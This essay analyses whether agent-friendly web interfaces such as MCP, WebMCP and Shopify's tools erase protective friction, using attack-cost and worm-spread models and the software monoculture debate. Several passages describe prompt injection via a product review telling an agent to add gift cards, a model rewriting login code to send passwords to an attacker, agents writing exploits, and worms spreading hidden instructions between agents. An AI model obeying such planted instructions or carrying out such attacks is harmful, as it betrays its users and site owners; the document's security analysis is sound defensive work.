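# Does making the web easier for AI agents remove friction that protected it?

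## What an agent-friendly web changes, and what protected the old one

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, through software tools or a web browser, to complete a task for a user. Designers built most of the web for people, who look at a page and click, and until recently agents had to use it in much the same way. AI companies, browser makers and online shops are now adding agent-facing interfaces, which describe operations, such as "search the catalogue" or "create a cart", that an agent can call directly instead of using pages and buttons. These interfaces follow common standards, so an agent that can use one site can use the next with little extra work.

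The same may hold for attackers. Websites differ in layout, forms and underlying software, so an attack written for one site often needed rework before it worked on another. Security researchers call these differences heterogeneity, and they call the opposite, where most systems run the same component and share its flaws, a monoculture. How much heterogeneity protected websites is disputed, and so is how standard interfaces affect that protection. Capable AI attackers may be able to handle each site's oddities with little effort, whether or not sites adopt standard interfaces.

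### One order, placed two ways

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to reorder the coffee they bought last month from a small online shop. With no special interface, the agent opens the shop in a browser and works from what it can extract from each page. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to developers by Kulikowski and More, lists three sources: a screenshot, the page's HTML, and the accessibility tree, a condensed list of buttons, links and fields that browsers prepare for screen readers. The agent has to use these to find the link to past orders, find the coffee, pick the right bag size from a menu whose options don't show in a screenshot until the menu is opened, dismiss a pop-up, and fill in a checkout form field by field. It can misread the page at any of these steps.

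Reading pages this way can also be expensive. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) note that the full element tree of a page can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to charge for their models). They estimate that a 20-step task with the model GPT-4.1 could cost roughly $40. That is close to a worst case, since it assumes an enormous page at every step, and screenshots take fewer tokens. But an automated attacker exploring an unfamiliar site faces the same kind of expense.

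To place the same order at a shop that runs on the e-commerce platform Shopify, an agent in the shopper's browser can use the operations listed in Shopify's *Web MCP tools*. It opens the order history with manage_orders, and the shopper logs in if necessary. The agent still has to read the name of the coffee off that page, because manage_orders doesn't return a list of past orders. It then finds the coffee with search_catalog, checks sizes, prices and stock with get_product, and fills an empty cart with create_cart. Calling proceed_to_checkout moves the browser tab to the checkout page, where a different set of tools becomes available. The agent fills in the address and payment with update_checkout and, once the buyer confirms the order, places it with complete_checkout. Each call takes named inputs, and most return structured data. Outside the order history page, the agent doesn't have to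 guess which buttons to press, and the same routine should work nearly unchanged at the next Shopify shop.

How much better this works is less clear than its promoters suggest. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates one booking task side by side, with more than 40 page elements for the agent to parse in one version and three tools for it to call in the other. This illustrates the idea but does not measure success rates. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reviewed the official material in August 2026 and found no performance comparisons from Chrome or OpenAI, and no figures from OpenAI or Shopify for completed tasks, errors or purchases.

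### The layers of the agent-friendly web

The simplest layer is text that is unambiguous to a model. Jeremy Howard's llms.txt, proposed in 2024, is a file in which a site owner explains the site's content to language models. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) treats it as an early step towards pages that include their own explanations. Clean markup also makes the page itself easier for a model to interpret. Kulikowski and More advise developers to use real button elements, tie labels to the fields they describe, keep layouts stable from page to page, and avoid transparent overlays that hide controls. Most of this is old accessibility advice, and site owners can follow it without waiting for browser makers or standards bodies.

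Callable tools form the next layer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for agents to call external tools. A sample call in Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own blog, names a tool ("search"), passes it one argument ("otters") and identifies the program making the call. Every MCP server accepts messages in this format, whatever it does with them. MCP is well established. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth release of the specification and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of its development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the growth is clear. Microsoft's NLWeb, an open-source project from 2025, builds on this layer. It lets a site answer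 natural-language questions about its own content, and an NLWeb installation also works as an MCP server.

WebMCP brings the idea into the browser. A web page registers tools, and an agent in the browser finds and calls them. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, requires each tool to have a unique name, a description in ordinary language and a function to run. A tool may also have a formal schema of its inputs and a hint that it only reads data. An MCP server can run anywhere and answer at any time, whereas WebMCP tools exist only while the page is open. They act within the user's live session, so if the user has logged in, the tools operate on a logged-in page.

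Companies have deployed WebMCP widely before anyone has agreed that it should be a standard. The draft is neither a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, nor on its standards track. In June 2026, the community group that wrote it was transferring it to a formal working group (W3C, 2026). Two months later, the architecture, privacy and security reviewers had still not responded (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). The draft also keeps changing. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) describes functions that the editors cut in the spring and an interface that they moved from one browser object to another. Chrome's *Intent to Experiment* schedules a public trial in versions 149 to 156 of the browser and estimates a full release in version 157. Microsoft's Edge has also run a trial. Mozilla is neutral, and WebKit, the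 engine behind Apple's Safari, opposes the proposal.

None of that delayed deployment. On 5 August, Shopify announced that the tools were live on every shop built with Liquid, its template language (*WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*, 2026). As Search Engine Journal reported, the infrastructure company Cloudflare followed a day later with a preview that adds WebMCP to its customers' pages, and on 25 August OpenAI enabled the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app to call such tools.

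Shopping protocols are the most specialised layer. They set a standard format for carts, checkouts and orders, so that an agent can buy from different merchants in the same way. Shopify uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents can reach through either MCP or WebMCP. UCP is in production, but companies have been more careful about the last step, payment. The Keyword reports that since March 2026 all Shopify stores can appear in ChatGPT by default, but buyers who could once pay inside the chat now finish on the merchant's own site. storekit, which runs online ordering pages for food venues, gives agents seven tools, none of which opens the checkout.

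### Friction by design and by accident

Friction is anything that makes each use of a site take time, money or attention. Site owners add some of it deliberately. A login ties each action to an account. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to check that a visitor is human, adds work for a bot on every visit, and a rate limit caps how many requests one visitor can send. Marro and Torr mention a more aggressive tool, Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense to use up their resources.

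Other friction is an accident of how a site grew. An "Add to cart" button that moves between product categories or a confusing date picker can slow down a bot, but neither was designed to do so. Lù and colleagues describe a case in which developers rewrite a site in a newer JavaScript framework. The page looks exactly the same to human visitors, but the agent receives completely different input.

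Agent-facing interfaces are meant to remove accidental friction. They can leave deliberate friction in place, and Shopify has made an effort to keep it. Under the rules in Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents*, an outside agent can build a cart on Shopify's MCP server without credentials, but it needs an access token or a signed request to create a checkout, and its rate limits depend on how it identifies itself. For some purchases, including business-to-business orders, agents have no checkout tools in the browser, so the buyer has to complete the purchase on the page. A company that wants its agent to complete purchases itself needs Shopify's permission.

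Still, deliberate and accidental protections are hard to separate in practice. An odd form can stop a crude bot even though nobody meant it to. If a standard interface makes the form irrelevant, the owner loses a defence they didn't know they had and so is unlikely to replace it. This protection seems to me too weak to rely on, but it may have been most of what a small site without security staff had.

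Deliberate friction is becoming less effective for other reasons. Marro and Torr cite AkiraBot, a spam program that used an OpenAI model to write its messages, got past CAPTCHAs, and reached more than 80,000 websites. Site owners can respond with harder puzzles, but Lù and colleagues point out that these also shut out legitimate human visitors. Enforcing robots.txt, the file in which a site asks crawlers to stay away, would not help much either, because it would restrict an agent that assists a disabled user as much as one that harvests pages.

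### Four things that can be uniform

People who call the agent-friendly web "standardised" may mean that sites share a specification, a library, a configuration, or visitors that run on the same model. Sites can share one of these without sharing the others, and a flaw in one does not necessarily affect the rest.

A specification fixes the form of messages, and two programs can follow it without sharing any code. Lù and colleagues give the example of two MCP servers whose functions for fetching a file have the same name but different inputs. The GitHub server's function takes the owner and the repository, while the GitLab server's takes a project number. The code for handling MCP messages also varies. The project's list of releases, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes separate development kits for Python, TypeScript, Go, C# and Ruby, so a parsing bug in the Ruby kit may well be absent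 from the Go kit. But all the kits inherit any mistake in the specification itself. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, warned that standards are themselves a monoculture, which attackers will study because so many systems follow them.

Sharing a library makes sites even more alike. In August 2026 the WebMCP group resolved to host an official polyfill, a script that supplies a new browser feature to browsers that lack it. If thousands of sites load that script, they will all carry its bugs. Cloudflare's preview has a similar effect. It inserts a line into each page it serves to load a bridge script that registers the tools, so sites share that script however much their own code differs.

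Configuration can also be uniform, and Shopify is the clearest case. Shopify told merchants in its announcement that there was nothing to install or configure. The shops received ten tools in August, and by late November the documented list had grown to seventeen, including the one that places orders on eligible checkouts. Search Engine Journal noted in August that the documentation did not address whether merchants could turn off individual tools or edit their descriptions. A bad default would reach every such shop at once, but so would a fix, which is the usual and fairly good argument for central management.

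The model behind an agent is easy to overlook because it belongs to the visitor, not the site. At launch, OpenAI's browser feature worked with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Text that misleads one of them on a coffee shop's page may also mislead it on a bank's page, so concentration in a few models is a security concern. Marro and Torr worry about the same concentration for commercial reasons, because agents may free users from closed platforms only to lock them into a few models and agent frameworks.

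### Configuration, technology and trust

Which of these is important depends on the attack. In their report on a 2007 workshop on software monoculture, Schneider and his colleague Ken Birman divide attacks into three classes according to whose mistake the attacker exploits.

A configuration attack exploits software that an administrator, or a user installing it, has set up badly. In an example from Lù and colleagues, someone connects an agent directly to a site's internal programming interface with a key that grants too much access. The agent can then act without the password prompt or two-factor check that would stop a person, and so can anyone who gains control of the agent.

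Technology attacks exploit errors in the software's code or design, which are the builder's fault. Suppose the WebMCP polyfill mishandled a tool's input, so that a specially written argument ran as code on the page. An attacker who found the bug could use it on every site that loaded the faulty version.

A trust attack exploits a system designer's assumption that some client or server can be trusted. For agents, the typical case is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. A review on the coffee page, for example, might contain an instruction to add gift cards to the cart. For this reason, Shopify warns agent developers to treat merchant and third-party text in tool responses as data. Tool descriptions can also contain hidden instructions, a risk identified in Chrome's own security guidance.

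How much work it takes to make a known attack succeed on one more target therefore depends on the class of attack. Differences in code can make a technology attack hard to transfer. They do little against the poisoned review, because the agent will probably read it whatever the code. The differences that matter for that attack are those among models and among the safeguards around them.

### Whether refusing the interfaces would help

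Lù and colleagues make the fullest case for interfaces designed for agents from the start. They propose an Agentic Web Interface based on six principles: it should be standardised, human-centred, safe, economical in what it shows the agent, cheap to host and easy for developers to maintain. They argue that it would be safer because sites could control what agents do. A site could allow an agent more actions than its existing programming interface offers but fewer than a human gets, require the user's confirmation before the agent deletes an account, and use a queue to limit how many agents are on the site at once.

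The proposal would also make sites more uniform than MCP does. Each MCP server defines its own functions, whereas under an Agentic Web Interface the same high-level action would have the same outcome on different sites, much as a standard JavaScript object behaves the same way in every browser. That uniformity would help an agent buying shoes, but it could help a malicious agent for the same reason. Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype, so the safety benefits are only intentions, and nobody can yet weigh them against the risks of greater uniformity.

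Marro and Torr think the choice matters less than it appears to, because agents can use closed sites anyway. Language models can operate pages meant for humans, which makes it hard to keep an interface closed. They also make open interfaces easier to use, because they can translate between data formats and write the connecting code that engineers used to write by hand. Marro and Torr conclude that interoperability, the ability of different services to exchange data and functions, is now "effectively unavoidable". Their main evidence is WebArena, a benchmark of errands on working copies of websites, where agents' best success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans.

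This is strong evidence that accidental friction no longer keeps agents out, but weaker evidence about attackers, because WebArena tests ordinary use of sites that don't try to resist. An agent can order coffee from a shop's site without finding a flaw in its software. Marro and Torr also concede that clicking through pages is less efficient than calling an interface directly, and that a minor change in a page's code can break an agent's routine in ways that are hard to notice. Even if access is "unavoidable", it can take more effort on one site than on another, and for someone attacking a hundred thousand sites, a small difference per site adds up.

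They do establish that offering WebMCP should be compared with keeping an idiosyncratic site that capable agents, including hostile ones, can increasingly read. Declining to offer it doesn't bring back the web of ten years ago, when most bots needed a script for each site.

The dispute comes down to two testable claims. The first is that differences between sites protected them. If so, attackers should have needed real effort for each additional target, attacks on widely shared software should have spread further than attacks on rare software, and defenders who deliberately introduced differences should have slowed attackers down. The second is that standardisation removes this protection. If so, the same attacker should succeed more often, or with less effort, through a standard interface than through a site's ordinary pages, and the gap should remain as attackers improve. This second claim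 could be wrong because sites that share a specification still run different code. It could also be wrong because adapting an attack to a new site already takes so little effort that there was little protection left to remove, in which case the interfaces would not have caused the loss of the old defence.

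## Models of attack cost and spread

The two claims are about how much one more target costs an attacker and how far an attacker can get with a single flaw. Security researchers have simple models of both, some borrowed from the study of disease. The models can't show what happens on real sites, but they do show which quantities matter, and the result for attack cost depends heavily on one of them.

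### What an attack is worth

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a deliberately simple equation, which they adapt from earlier work on ransomware:

value = (profit per exploit) × (number affected) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit)

An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in software. The attacker pays the cost of developing it once, whether the software has a thousand users or a million, which explains why obscure software used to be fairly safe. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same point about reverse engineering and testing, which take about as much work however few people use the program.

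The equation assumes an attacker who wants money, who can trade time for money at a steady rate, and who earns the same average profit from each victim. It doesn't apply well to a spy agency or someone with a grudge.

For websites it also lacks a term for the cost of reworking the attack for each new site. With that adaptation cost added, the equation becomes

value = N × (g − a) − D

where N is the number of sites, g the expected gain per site, a the adaptation cost per site and D the cost of discovering the flaw and building the first exploit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 10,000 sites, that each yields $50 on average, and that discovery costs $5,000.

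| How the attacker gets from one site to the next | Adaptation cost per site | Result of attacking all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interfaces, a person adapts the attack | $200 | loses $1,505,000 |
| Separate interfaces, an AI adapts the attack | $5 | earns $445,000 |
| Shared interface, the attack works almost unchanged | $0.10 | earns $494,000 |

When a person has to adapt the attack to each site, the attacker would lose $150 per site and so attacks none of them. Standardising would then make the attack worth $494,000. If an AI can do the same work for $5, the sites have already lost most of that protection, and standardising adds $49,000, or 11%, to the attack's value. The harm added by standardising therefore depends on how far the cost of adaptation has already fallen.

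Attackers' profits are only a rough guide to victims' losses. In the example, the attacker hits all 10,000 sites in both profitable cases, so the sites lose about the same either way. The extra $49,000 in profit matters mainly because it attracts more attackers.

The result also depends on the gain per site. With a $50 gain, attacking every site is profitable as long as adaptation costs less than $49.50, and both the AI's $5 and the shared interface's $0.10 are well below that. If the attack is spam that brings in only $3 a site, the attacker loses money on every site with the AI but still earns $24,000 with the shared interface. So even when AI adaptation is cheap, standard interfaces could expose sites to low-value abuse that the differences between sites still deter.

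The $0.10 figure also assumes that the sites share whatever the attack exploits and not just a specification, which is a strong assumption. If the flaw is in one site's own code, the second row of the table may apply instead, or the attacker may have to find a new flaw and pay D again.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts the price of an exploit at perhaps $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how new and reliable it is. With a discovery cost of $50,000, the two profitable cases would earn $400,000 and $449,000. The gap between them stays at $49,000 because the attacker pays for discovery in both.

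### Why most people escape most attacks

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research studied the effort an attacker spends on each target well before language models could reduce it. In his 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he tried to explain why only a small fraction of nearly two billion Internet users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many didn't take basic precautions. He argued that attacks requiring some effort for each victim can reach very few people.

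Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, distinguishes scalable from non-scalable attacks. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, an attack is scalable when C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N), so that doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost. Spam and phishing emails are scalable. An attack is non-scalable when its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets, as it does when a criminal has to research each victim. He argues that most types of attack are non-scalable and that human attackers are scarce, since even two million of them would face a thousand users each.

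Only one of the table's two profitable attacks is scalable by Herley's test. Through the shared interface, attacking 10,000 sites costs $6,000 and attacking 20,000 costs $7,000. When an AI adapts the attack to each site, the cost rises from $55,000 to $105,000, which is close to double, yet the attack still earns $445,000. The test worked as a guide to danger because effort per target used to mean human effort, which was expensive. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. That might open an occasional bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth. A language model that reads social media cheaply lowers that cost.

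Cheaper adaptation also changes who is worth attacking. In the 2010 paper, an attacker who spends effort on each victim has to choose victims worth well above the average, which rules out nearly everyone because wealth is so concentrated. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sites yield $2,000 each and the rest about $30, which keeps the average at $50. A person who spends $200 per site can attack the richest hundred and clear $175,000, but would lose money on the other 9,900. At $5 per site, those become profitable too, so the sites with most to lose from cheap adaptation are small ones, like the coffee shop, that weren't worth a human attacker's time.

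Choosing victims also has a cost. Suppose instead that 1% of sites yield $5,000 and the rest yield nothing, so the average is again $50, but the attacker can't tell in advance which sites are profitable. A human who spends $200 of work per attempt must succeed at least 4% of the time to break even, and so needs a visible sign that is about four times as common among the profitable sites as among the others. Herley shows how hard such signs are to find when profitable targets are rare. An attacker who spends $5 per attempt breaks even with one success in 1,000 tries, and so can attack at random.

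His point that breaking into an account doesn't guarantee getting money out of it holds up better against cheap AI than the rest of his argument. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to pass funds on, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. He also cites a market in which 1,000 hijacked computers sold for $100 to $180. If each victim were worth that little, less than 20 cents, neither of the table's profitable rows would still show a profit. An online shop that holds customer data should be worth more than a home computer, but the $50 figure is a guess, and the equation leaves out any limit on how many victims an attacker can make money from.

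### What adaptation costs now

The $5 in the table is also illustrative, but Carlini and colleagues ran two experiments that come close to measuring it. In the first, they set up five web applications in four programming languages and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of each server. The model had to find the code that handles logins, change it to send every password to the attacker, and restart the application. The same prompt worked on the first attempt for all five, except that one server failed to restart. In the second, the model operated a bank's website through code injected into the page and set up a $500 transfer. This took 11 clicks and 7 form entries and cost about $3, mostly because the model kept rereading the page's HTML. The real bank would have asked for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient. Both experiments assume that the attacker already has access, so they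 measure the cost of exploiting access to an unfamiliar system, not the cost of gaining it.

In a third experiment, the team asked the same model to look for vulnerabilities in the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 19 were vulnerable, three of them severely. One extension fetched its settings from a domain whose registration had expired, so anyone who bought the domain could have run code in every user's browser. The search cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw. The team still judged such attacks unprofitable, since the average reward for reporting a similar flaw in a product with millions of users was $501. They also found that models of the time could not write working exploits for these flaws.

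Both of those results date from 2025, and newer models have surpassed them. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) describes an agent that reads a package of JavaScript code, proposes a flaw, writes an exploit, runs it and tries again if it fails. The agent uses GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap model. On 260 recently released packages that a pattern search had flagged as suspicious, it produced exploits for 84, and 36 of those passed a strict manual check. The best older tool managed two. Model fees averaged about 9 cents per package across all the paper's tests. If that average holds for these 260, each valid exploit cost about 64 cents, not counting the manual check.

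The same researchers also tested whether superficial differences slow the agent down. They took 143 packages with known flaws, renamed the variables and functions, removed the comments and changed the formatting. The agent exploited 108 of the originals and 107 of the altered versions. The exception was a library of more than 1,000 files, which the agent couldn't navigate without meaningful names. Superficial differences therefore give small programs almost no protection against an attacker with this tool, though they may give large ones some. But the agent could read all the source code, whereas an attacker usually can't read the code on a shop's server and has to probe it from outside.

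*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence published up to November 2026 and found that AI agents now discover and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human help, and that about nine in ten of their reports are correct. In Carlini and colleagues' test, about one in three were. Models that anyone can download can also do this. In October, 94.5% of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports on one production codebase were correct. Restricting the strongest models gives only a short delay, because downloadable models reached this standard about 14 months after the first system did and trail the strongest models by about eight months on benchmarks.

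Turning a confirmed flaw into a profitable attack still takes further work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) accepts that models make it cheaper to read unfamiliar code and explore many targets at once, but warns that a dependable exploit chain still costs more than running the model. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of real intrusions to AI agents, although attackers have certainly used them. $5 looks like a fair guess for simple attacks on small sites and may already be too high, but it is surely too low for well-defended sites.

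### One fix or ten thousand

The models so far leave out how defenders respond. A flaw in a shared interface needs one fix, probably from a company with security staff. If 10,000 sites each have their own version of the flaw, 10,000 owners have to learn of it and fix it, and many won't. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the extensions' developers, and one developer replied and fixed the problem. Ni and colleagues had heard from three maintainers about the 36 flaws they found. According to a 2024 study of the Chrome extension store by Hsu, Tran and Fass, cited in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), half of the vulnerable extensions were still unpatched two years after disclosure.

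Larger programmes show the same pattern. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the vulnerabilities that finders sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected and checked their reports. Developers fixed 71% within 90 days when a testing service was built into their own workflow. The programmes' reports also differ in severity and validity, so how the reports reach developers can't explain the whole difference in fix rates. But a small site with an unusual design and no security contact is very different from the software in the 71% case.

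Adding fixes to the worked example can reverse its ranking. Suppose the company behind the shared interface repairs the flaw everywhere after the attacker has reached 1,000 of the 10,000 sites. The attacker earns $44,900. If the sites instead have separate interfaces, half of the owners have fixed theirs, and the attacker has to spend $5 on each site before finding out whether it has been fixed, the attacker earns $195,000. With these invented numbers, the shared interface is much safer.

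The reversal depends on the fix arriving in time. An attack that needs no adaptation can reach 10,000 sites very quickly, but vendors are slow to fix flaws. Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerabilities to software makers, and found that the median time from report to fix had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Unless a hosted platform applies the fix for them, sites then have to install it, which adds more delay. In one comparison the researchers cite, silent updates took 27 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines, and manual ones took 41. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and in demonstrations AI models have turned public fixes for browsers into working exploits within hours.

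*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, models a large group of AI agents built on the same underlying model. When harm can spread from one participant to others, each participant spends too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to others. The parameters are illustrative, so the results show the direction of the effect but not its size. A single company that controls the shared component has a reason to spend more, provided it bears some of the losses.

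### How splitting a population slows a worm

In the cost equation, one attacker works through a list of sites. A worm, which copies itself from victim to victim without a person directing each step, needs a different model. The simplest is the equation for a disease from which nobody recovers:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the fraction of sites infected, and β is the number of other sites that each infected site attacks per hour. Growth is proportional to i because every infected site attacks others, and to 1 − i because attacks on sites that are already infected achieve nothing. The infected fraction follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then very fast, then slowly again as the worm runs out of targets. Starting from one infected site among N, the worm reaches half of them after ln(N − 1)/β hours. With 10,000 sites and β equal to 1, that takes 9.2 hours, though real worms have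 spread much faster.

The sites can be divided into m equal groups that run different software, so that a worm in one group can't infect another. If the worm picks its targets at random from the whole population, only one attempt in m lands on a site it can infect, so its growth rate falls from β to β/m.

| Number of groups | Sites in each group | Time to infect half of the first group | Most sites the worm can infect |
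|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 17 hours | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 69 hours | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 19 days | 100 |

When the sites are divided into ten groups, the worm reaches at most a tenth of them and takes nearly three days to infect 500. When they are undivided, it infects 5,000 within the first working day.

The extra time can determine whether an outbreak happens. Suppose defenders clean up an infected site after five hours on average, so that they remove 20% of infections every hour. In the undivided population, each infected site attacks one new site per hour, and the worm spreads much faster than defenders can remove it. If cleaned sites can be reinfected, infections level off at 80% of the population. With ten groups, each infected site finds a suitable victim only once every ten hours, and the worm dies out. Nagaraj and Lee describe a similar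 threshold for AI agents that depend on one another, and they list segmentation as one way to avoid crossing it.

These results are best cases for heterogeneity, since the model assumes that infected sites choose targets blindly, that all sites are equally exposed and that nothing crosses between groups. A worm that recognises the software it can infect wastes no attempts on other sites, and infects half of a group of 1,000 in 6.9 hours. It still cannot leave its group, but heterogeneity no longer slows it down. If even one cross-group attempt in a hundred succeeds and nobody cleans up infected sites, the worm eventually infects every group, so the division only delays it. An AI worm that writes a new attack for each host, as one has done in the laboratory, makes the groups behave almost like one, although writing each attack slows it down.

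In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a compromised agent can persuade other agents as well as attack their software, and once persuasion spreads by itself, dividing the technical network no longer contains the outbreak. The same could happen on the web if agents carried hidden instructions from one site to another. Sites with completely different code would then be exposed to the same worm, because the agents visiting them run on the same few models.

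An attacker can also pay to get into more groups, so the two models can be combined. With the earlier figures and ten groups, ten exploits cost $50,000, and the attacker still nets $449,000 if the sites within each group share an interface. With a hundred groups, the attack is no longer profitable, because each group of 100 sites yields $4,990 and finding a flaw in it costs $5,000. But if AI cuts the cost of discovery to $500, the sites would need about a thousand groups to get the same protection. A fixed amount of variety protects less as finding flaws gets cheaper, and few kinds of web software come in a thousand truly different versions.

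### When more variety lowers security

The group model assumes that every version of the software is equally hard to attack. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. They represent a network as a graph of applications, library functions and operating-system functions, give each a probability of being vulnerable, and simulate an attacker who has a set of exploits and moves along the connections. Diversity did not always improve security in these simulations, and adding poor-quality versions could make the whole network less secure.

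A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose every site runs the same well-made program, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker has an exploit for it. On average, the attacker can compromise 10% of sites. Now suppose four-fifths of the sites switch, in equal numbers, to four cheaper programs, each with a 40% chance of being exploitable. The average share of sites the attacker can compromise rises to 34%, and the chance that at least one program is exploitable rises from 10% to 88%. But the chance that the attacker can compromise every site drops from 10% to about 0.3%.

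Whether that is an improvement depends on what the defender fears. In a company network, where one weak computer can give an attacker a path to the rest, the 88% is alarming. For thousands of unconnected shops, the average loss probably matters most, and it has more than tripled. Someone worried about a collapse of online commerce might accept that higher average loss to make total failure very unlikely. On the web, the comparison is often between one carefully maintained interface and many home-made ones, which may well be weaker.

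The 0.3% figure also assumes that the five programs fail independently. Chen and colleagues found that this assumption exaggerates how much extra work diversity creates for an attacker, because separate programs can share vulnerabilities. AI-written code may make this problem worse. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three versions of a program written by language models provided 0.43 of the benefit of three independent versions. Site owners who ask the same few models for a unique site may therefore get sites that look different but contain the same mistakes.

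Defenders can also change which version runs where over time. Chen, Cam and Xu (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, simulated this and found that reshuffling on a fixed schedule helped only when defenders did it often and across much of the network, which is expensive. Reshuffling in response to detected attacks slowed the attacker more. They caution that these findings may not hold outside the settings they simulated.

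## Vulnerability records and the argument over software monoculture

The model of a divided population assumes that a worm in one group can't infect another, which is true only if different programs have different flaws. It also assumes that every site within a group has the same flaws. Security researchers have disputed both assumptions since 2003, at first in an argument about Microsoft Windows. Researchers can test the first assumption with public records of software flaws.

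### The case against a single system

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to society. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. They distinguished two kinds of attack that could harm society. One hits a unique system, such as airport flight control, and a government can concentrate money and trained staff on protecting it. The other is a cascade, in which each compromised computer attacks others.

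Engineers usually prepare for failure with redundancy, such as a backup generator or a duplicate database. This works well against random faults, because two copies rarely fail by chance at the same time. It does little against a cascade, because if every copy has the same flaw and the attack can reach them all, the extra copies fail too. Geer and colleagues concluded that the risk has to be spread across different kinds of computers and operating systems, as farmers spread theirs by growing more than one crop.

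In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Dave Aucsmith later that year, Geer wrote that when all platforms are exactly alike, an attack requires no decisions and only has to find computers it hasn't yet hit. In the cost equation, the adaptation cost is then close to zero. A column in *Communications of the ACM* added that a monoculture makes an attack more tempting to build, because the results will be more spectacular.

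The 2003 report has two weaknesses as evidence. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, although it stated that the researchers had reached their conclusions independently. The report also combines two complaints, that Windows was so widely used and that it was complex and had many security flaws, and only the first applies to monocultures in general.

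Geer and colleagues complained that Microsoft had too few standard interfaces. Without published, stable ways to exchange data, customers couldn't replace a Microsoft program with a rival's, so the monoculture sustained itself. By the same reasoning, MCP and WebMCP could make the web more varied, since agents could still use a shop that changed its e-commerce platform or wrote its own server. So far, Shopify's rollout has worked against variety, with one company's implementation reaching a huge number of shops on the same day.

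### Ranum's objection and Schneier's second thoughts

Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, replied in 2003 that machines running the same software still differ from one another. In a post to the Firewall Wizards mailing list, Ranum (2005) still called the idea of a software monoculture "ridiculous" and added that administration costs rise sharply as systems become more varied. There was some evidence for his first point, because the Blaster worm did not affect all Windows users equally. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted that organisations which had installed the available patches didn't have to worry about the flaw the worm used, and that those with firewalls on individual machines were relatively unharmed. Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, questioned whether "essentially the same software" means anything definite when a program exists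 in many versions and configurations.

Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors (not Fred Schneider, who ran the Air Force workshop), told eWeek in 2006 that the risk was even greater than in 2003 and that monoculture persisted because it was cheaper. In 2010, he still thought monocultures were dangerous, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* he listed three flaws in the argument he had signed.

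He began with Ranum's point. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. The rest had updated antivirus software, were behind stricter firewalls or differed in some other way. This is good evidence that computers with the same operating system don't share every weakness. It is weaker evidence that the damage will be small, since ten million computers may be plenty for an attacker.

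Ranum's point also applies poorly to centrally hosted software. Two companies that run Windows may have installed different patches, but two shops on the same hosted platform almost always run the same version of its code behind the same defences. They still differ in their catalogues, page designs and add-ons. The small differences that saved most computers from Storm may be much rarer among agent-friendly shops.

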